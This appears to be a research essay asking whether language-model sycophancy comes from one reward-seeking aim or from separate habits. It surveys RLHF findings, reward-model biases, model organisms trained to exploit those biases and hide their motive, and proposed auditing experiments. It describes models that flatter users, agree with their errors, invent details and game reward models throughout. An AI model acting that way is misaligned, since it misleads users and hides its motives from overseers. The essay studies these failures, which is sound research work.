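The case for one disposition starts with chatbot training data. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that people, and the preference models trained on their choices, sometimes favour a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes later work in which some types of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF, possibly because preference signals favour agreeable answers.

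Cheng and colleagues looked for several forms in the same preference data. In three datasets of answers to requests for advice, the preferred answers validated the user 38 per cent of the time and the rejected ones 33 per cent. Indirectness was also more common in the preferred answers, by 58 to 54 per cent. Both differences appeared again in a separate dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. Framing was about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the data gave no reason to learn it. These differences are small, but preference training can exaggerate a small difference, as the experiment with bold headings showed. (There, unlike here, every pair differed in the same way.)

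More direct evidence comes from training against one form of sycophancy and measuring the others. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to teach a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to show one form only where people had shown it. The answers in each training pair differed in that form. The scores below are percentage points above the human rate on requests for advice. The first row covers all the requests, and the other rows cover only those held out from training.

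| Trained to correct | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 73 | 30 |
| Validation | −12 | 36 | 27 |
| Indirectness | 6 | −4 | 18 |
| Framing | 53 | 67 | 32 |

Training against validation halved excess indirectness, and training against indirectness removed nearly all the excess validation. We would expect smaller effects if the two were unrelated habits. Framing was the exception, since training against validation changed it little and training against framing itself did not change it at all.

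A simpler explanation is that the pairs chosen to differ in validation also differed in directness, since an answer that skips "it's completely normal to feel this way" may often get to the point sooner. DPO would then have trained both habits even if the model had no link between them. Researchers could check this by choosing pairs that differ in validation but match in directness and framing. If indirectness still fell, the two habits would have to be connected inside the model.

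People also perceive the forms of sycophancy as related. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants rated conversations with chatbots. The ratings fell into three groups, which the team named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. One general factor accounted for an estimated 70 per cent of the variation in total scores in one study and 61 per cent in the next, but a model with only that factor fitted the ratings significantly worse than a model with three factors.

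However, in the two studies behind these estimates, the researchers had instructed one chatbot to be agreeable and flattering and the other to challenge the user. An instruction that raises both agreement and flattery will make them correlate even if nothing else connects them. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how people perceive sycophancy than of how models acquire it. Still, the instruction affected some measures more than others. In the first study, it raised uncritical agreement by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale and excitement by only 0.4.

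In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Rehani and colleagues describe the chatbot as too focused on telling users what they wanted to hear. This one update evidently changed the model's manner as a whole, which is roughly what we would expect if sycophancy were a single disposition. But an update can combine several changes to training, and a general impression of flattery doesn't show whether the model also agreed with more factual errors. To use the episode as evidence, researchers would need scores for each form of sycophancy from before and after the update. ELEPHANT reports scores only for an earlier version of the model.

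### Does suppressing one form bring out another?

If a model has a standing aim of pleasing users, blocking one way of pleasing them might lead it to rely more on other ways. For example, a model that can no longer say "great question" might reassure the user instead. Separate habits shouldn't compensate for each other, so such substitution would be a reason to suspect a common aim.

Coetzee, an independent writer, claims to have seen this over several months of work with Claude. After he banned a list of flattering and hedging phrases, the model began to soften its claims and give in to corrections. When he added instructions against that, it accepted a doubtful premise of his without checking it. This is very weak evidence, because one user logged only seven incidents without a comparison, and the model helped write the report. He may also have noticed the later problems only because the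 earlier ones no longer distracted him.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of substitution, but ELEPHANT reports some relevant side effects. After training against indirectness, the Llama model validated both sides of a quarrel much less often in its full answers (21 per cent of pairs, down from 64). When it had to give a one-word verdict, however, it cleared both sides slightly more often (75 per cent of pairs, up from 68). ELEPHANT also tested a larger Llama tuned for truthfulness, which showed 18 points of excess validation on requests for advice, compared with 56 for the ordinary version, but accepted unsupported assumptions about 9 points more often.

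Both results fit substitution, but they could also be ordinary side effects of changing a model. For example, a model that has learned to be direct may be more willing to give the verdict "not at fault". Another of the team's remedies, rewriting the user's message in the third person, gave less consistent results. It made three models accept the narrator's framing more often in stories of wrongdoing and less often in bare statements of assumption. The DPO results in the table mostly show the opposite of substitution, since validation and indirectness fell together.

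The steering experiments don't help much here because Vennemeyer and colleagues mainly increased sycophantic agreement and praise. Increasing a rare behaviour can't show what a model does when it loses an established one.

### The missing evidence about motive

Neither the separate directions nor the joint changes show why a model flatters anyone. The rule used for the organisms makes the difficulty clear, with r and β again standing for the model's beliefs about its score and how strongly they move it:

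- log-odds of agreeing = a₁ + β · r₁
- log-odds of praising = a₂ + β · r₂

Steering towards praise adds to the second line only, whether β is large or zero. The two behaviours can therefore be steered independently even in a model that does both for the score. Similarly, a researcher who had found only the Haiku organism's separate features for emergencies and voting would have missed the shared features that came before them.

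Joint changes are just as ambiguous. Preference data that reward both validation and hedging can raise a₁ and a₂ together while β stays at zero, which would give the model two habits without a common aim. Similarly, if developers train against one habit using pairs of answers that differ in both, the two would weaken together.

A few results narrow the possibilities. *When Truth Is Overridden* reports that a user's plain statement of opinion reliably induces false agreement, while a claim to be an expert makes a negligible difference. If models agreed because they took the user's view as evidence, an expert's view should have counted for more. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post about emotion representations in language models, reports that internal directions for seeking validation and complying did not drive sycophancy, which counts against the idea that models flatter because they seek approval.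 But a model could be indifferent to the user's approval and still flatter because flattery scores well.

None of these studies tests whether a production model flatters users because it expects a higher score. The experiment with mistaken users suggested earlier, adapted from Højmark and colleagues' method, would test this. It could also show whether one disposition underlies the different forms of sycophancy, if researchers planted different beliefs about how graders treat each form. One copy of a model would learn that graders reward praise and penalize agreement with errors, and a second copy would learn the reverse. If the model had a general urge to please users, the two copies would behave much alike. If its single aim were to score well, the first copy would flatter users while correcting their errors, and the second would agree with their errors without praising them.

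## How well do the trained models represent production models?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on a production model, so the most detailed evidence about a single objective comes from the Haiku and Llama model organisms. Their training differed from ordinary training in ways that probably made a single objective easier to acquire.

### Reading about biases and discovering them

The model organisms were trained on documents that explicitly described 52 biases and attributed them all to one study. Ordinary training makes high-scoring answers more likely without explaining to the model why they scored well. A production model might infer that confident answers score better, or it might become more confident without inferring this.

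A production model may also have read about reward models. OpenAI notes that language models take their expectations of how AI systems behave from internet text, which includes discussions of AI safety. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that documents about reward hacking could easily get into pretraining data, and may already have. But a production model's reading about reward models would be much patchier than the model organisms' reading, and it might not describe the reward model that the developer uses.

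In the rule used earlier, r(b) is the model's belief about how a bias affects its score. This would then be close to zero for most real biases, so even a model with a large β, which acts strongly on such beliefs, would have few to act on. It might not behave oddly until it learned something new about its reward model, which means its ordinary behaviour doesn't reliably show whether it has the disposition.

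The scoring also differed from that of a real reward model. In the Llama organism's DPO stage, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an answer one point for each supposed reward-model bias it exploited and nothing for being accurate or useful, so training always preferred the answer that exploited more biases. A real reward model also gives higher scores for qualities that people want. A production model could therefore earn most of the available reward by trying to answer well and learning a few quirks, so training would put less pressure on it to form a general tendency to exploit biases.

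### The biases of real reward models

The fictional biases were arbitrary by design. To find real ones in Skywork-V2-8B, Wang and colleagues had language models rewrite each answer so that one version had a certain feature and the other didn't, with as little else changed as possible. The strength of a bias is the average difference in score:

R(A) = average of (score with feature A − score without it)

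They counted a feature as a bias if R(A) was positive but Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judges, preferred the version with the feature less than half the time. Searching 20 topics produced 17 candidates for a final test on new prompts, and 10 of them passed. This table shows two features from the search stage and one that the researchers wrote themselves and tested on the new prompts:

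| Feature | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |
| Invented details about an event that never happened | +2.52 | 16% |

By the formula that links reward-model scores to preferences, a lead of 2.52 predicts that people will choose the answer with invented details about 93 per cent of the time.

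The search found the effect of extra spacing by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so a language model proposed that typos raise the score. Typos lowered it, as did repeated words, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it.

*One Bias After Another* measured several biases in its five reward models:

- **Agreement:** The team kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with the user 24 to 63 per cent of the time.
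- **Confidence:** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge.
- **Position:** Moving the correct answer around a list of options changed the results by 2 to 28 per cent.
- **Length:** An older reward model favoured long-winded answers to school maths problems. Several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.
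- **Style:** Scores correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

Many of these biases have a common theme. Invented details, a confident tone and agreement with the user all make an answer more satisfying to read, at least for someone who doesn't check it. Wang and colleagues' candidates included several more of this kind, such as claiming to have run a search, quoting a named official without a source, and telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance shows responsible scepticism. (Not every candidate passed the final test.)

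A model trained on some of these biases could start exploiting others because it had learned to sound authoritative or please the reader, even if it wasn't pursuing reward. The held-out test would therefore be much weaker evidence of an objective in a production model than in the model organisms, whose biases share no such theme.

The theme doesn't cover every bias, since few readers want triple spaces. The length bias could help to distinguish the explanations. Papers on RLHF often warn that reward models favour long answers, but some newer reward models penalize length on maths problems. Suppose developers train a model on such problems with one of these newer reward models. Its answers should at first get longer if it acts on what it has read, but shorter if the scores shape its habits directly. Long training would probably shorten them either way, so researchers would need to look at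 the early stages.

### Which biases would a model learn?

A reward model's bias affects a language model only if training gives it a chance to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses an idealized form of training in which the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(k·score) and then rescaled. The number k is the strength of the optimization. For any feature that an answer either has or lacks, it follows that

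odds after training = odds before training × (m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(k·score) among the original model's answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average among those without it. If the feature adds a fixed amount s to every answer's score, training adds k·s to the log-odds.

Suppose that k is 1 and a model invents details in 20 per cent of its answers about fictitious events. A bonus of 2.52 would raise this to about 76 per cent. If the model used triple spacing in one answer in a million, a bonus of 0.41 would raise that to only about 1.5 in a million. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found, because its answers rarely contain them.

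Agreeable answers could become more common even if they score worse than corrections on average, provided that a few of them score extremely well and the optimization is strong enough for those few to dominate m₁.

This calculation predicts how often a fully trained model would show each behaviour on its training prompts, but not whether the behaviours would come from separate habits or a single aim.

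There is less evidence about trained models than about reward models. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *One Bias After Another* tested whether a language model would pick up the biases through training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports experiments in which rewards often favoured agreement, causing behaviour to drift in every configuration considered. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* also found that optimizing answers against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for sycophancy.

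Wang and colleagues suggest that a preference for invented details may partly explain an earlier finding that RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. That finding now looks less secure, because the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a failed attempt to replicate it in one setting. When the researchers made the set-up more realistic, the reward hacking disappeared and training raised accuracy above 70 per cent.

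The clearest production case is a strange bias that nobody planted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

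The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. But during training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward for them did not apply. OpenAI thinks later training may have spread the habit by reusing answers that contained it. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had.

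*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar spread in small models trained by reinforcement learning on maths questions, with a reward confounded with the position of the answer. Several then chose option A more often on unrelated questions. In one test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose a harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, but swapping the options shows that the model was following position rather than content.

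The goblins and the preference for option A are both rewarded behaviours that spread to new contexts. A quirk can spread this way if its trigger is broad enough, so neither behaviour is much evidence of a unified objective. The model organisms provide stronger evidence because they began to exploit biases they had never practised. If anything, the goblins and the preference for option A suggest that biases discovered through reinforcement learning can produce persistent habits. But nobody reports testing whether GPT-5.5 would drop the goblins if it came to believe that graders disliked them.

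### Sycophancy without a list of biases

AuditBench shows that a model can be flattering or deferential without any connection to other biases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with only one of 14 behaviours. A "Flattery" model always flatters the user, a "Defer-To-Users" model agrees with users who are wrong, and an "Emotional Bond" model tries to make users attached to it. Each behaviour has four models, trained in different ways.

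Half of the models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators observed an AI called PRISM-4 showing the behaviour. After training, all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues report that flattery appeared in nearly every response.

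The document-trained models are particularly relevant to the imitation reading because their documents described what PRISM-4 does, not what a reward model rewards. Before the researchers trained the models against confessing, training on these documents was enough to produce the behaviour when a prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4. Imitation can therefore produce sycophancy without practice, at least when the model is told which character it is. The RM-sycophants' documents discussed language models in general, which may be one reason those organisms also needed practice.

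These models don't show that flattery and deference are separate in production, because the researchers trained the two behaviours separately. Running the Defer-To-Users test on the Flattery models would be a useful follow-up. If models trained only to flatter also agreed with more of users' errors, the two behaviours must already have been linked in the original Llama. That would support a shared disposition to please users that doesn't depend on beliefs about reward.

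AuditBench also shows that one habit can easily be mistaken for another. One of its models becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. An AI investigator read summaries that described this directly, but still mistook it for sycophancy. A developer could make the same mistake with a production model that gushes at its users.

### What organisms can and can't establish

The best argument for the RM-sycophants is that they can show what is possible. The Haiku organism's shared features and its response to newly learned preferences suggest that a language model can acquire an at least partly unified tendency to exploit reward-model biases, and one convincing example is enough to establish that. Sheshadri and colleagues also argue that the threat is realistic because exploiting flaws in reward models is a known problem that contributes to user sycophancy.

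The organisms are also useful for testing auditing methods, because researchers know what training they received. If an auditor reports that the Llama organism adds chocolate to recipes, anyone can check the answer against the list of biases. A report that the organism wants a high score is harder to mark, because the organism's motive is still in dispute. AuditBench avoids this problem by asking investigators to identify a behaviour rather than a motive.

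Model organisms provide very little evidence about how often production training leads to a unified objective. The researchers who made the two RM-sycophants were trying to produce one and chose methods that worked, such as DPO instead of SFT for the Llama organism.

*Three types of model organism* classifies model organisms by purpose. "Worst-case" organisms make a problem as hard as possible to test safety techniques, "natural" ones show what realistic training could produce, and "constructed" ones are deliberately given the property being studied. The RM-sycophants began as a test for auditors, but researchers who cite them as examples of misaligned goals are using them as constructed organisms. The post argues that findings from constructed organisms are more convincing when several independent construction methods give the same result. The Haiku and Llama organisms are only partly independent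 because they were trained on the same documents.

Results can fail to transfer even between closely related model organisms. Across AuditBench's tools, the AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models that learned it from documents and had the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of attempts on models that learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. If the method of installing a behaviour matters this much, there is little reason to expect either rate to hold for a production model that nobody deliberately gave the behaviour.

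Training can also damage a model organism in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested a range of published organisms in *Your model organisms might be fried*. Most had much less coherent preferences than the models they were built from and followed instructions less well. Document-trained Qwen models from AuditBench mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2 per cent of 18,584 answers, although the prompts did not identify them as PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 of these answers, 41 per cent of the mentions were complete non sequiturs.

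The word "fried" may be too strong. In the comments, one of AuditBench's creators says that its main results came from the Llama models, and another commenter argues that most of the organisms are about as good at being assistants as they were before. But the leaks still matter for judging whether a model has one objective, because a model that keeps bringing up its training documents could look as if it were always pursuing the same goal. Damage could also hide a goal. If training made the Llama organism's preferences less coherent, that might partly explain why it barely favoured the reward model over other evaluators.

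Researchers trained the model organisms to conceal their motive, so this concealment is also no evidence that a model that learned to seek reward by itself would hide its motive. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that the case for expecting reward-seekers to resist alignment training is strongest for those that please their overseers now to serve a later goal. It considers current reward-seeking more likely to be terminal, meaning that the model seeks reward for its own sake.

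Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception, sycophancy and related failures need stronger evidence before they can support decisions about deployment or regulation. This seems right for the RM-sycophants. They are a good reason to test production models for a unified objective, but only weak evidence that those models have one.

### An organism closer to production

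A more realistic model would learn its reward model's biases through reinforcement learning, without any document or prompt describing them. Redwood Research's reward-hacking models come closer to this, but they learned to exploit test files in programming tasks rather than a reward model's biases.

Researchers could start with an ordinary reward model and add a bonus to its score whenever an answer has one of, say, 30 chosen features. Wang and colleagues checked their search method in a similar way, by adding a fixed amount to the reward for answers that opened with a word like "Sure" or contained lists. Half of the features could be ways of pleasing the reader, such as praise and a confident tone, and the other half could be as arbitrary as mentioning goblins. The starting model should already show each feature occasionally, because reinforcement learning can't reward behavior that the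 model never produces.

The researchers would train a language model against this altered reward model and a control against the unaltered one. They would leave out some features of each kind to test later. The usual held-out test wouldn't work for the arbitrary features, since a model that has no information about a bias can't exploit it on purpose. They would need to tell the model about a new bias after training and see whether it responds more than the control does.

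| Test after training | Aim of scoring well | Aim of pleasing the reader | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader-pleasing feature that never earned a bonus | More common, if the model guesses that it scores well | More common | Little change, apart from spillover |
| Documents say that reward models like an arbitrary feature and readers dislike it | Adopts it | Avoids it | Little change |
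| Documents say that reward models now penalize praise, which readers still like | Praises less | Keeps praising | Keeps praising |

As in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the documents in the last two rows give the two parties opposite tastes and should never show an AI system acting on either party's tastes.

This organism would still be artificial, because the researchers would choose the bonuses and their sizes, though not the model's motive. If they repeated the training with different reward models and starting models, the share of runs that produced a general aim of scoring well would be a first estimate of how often this kind of training produces that aim.
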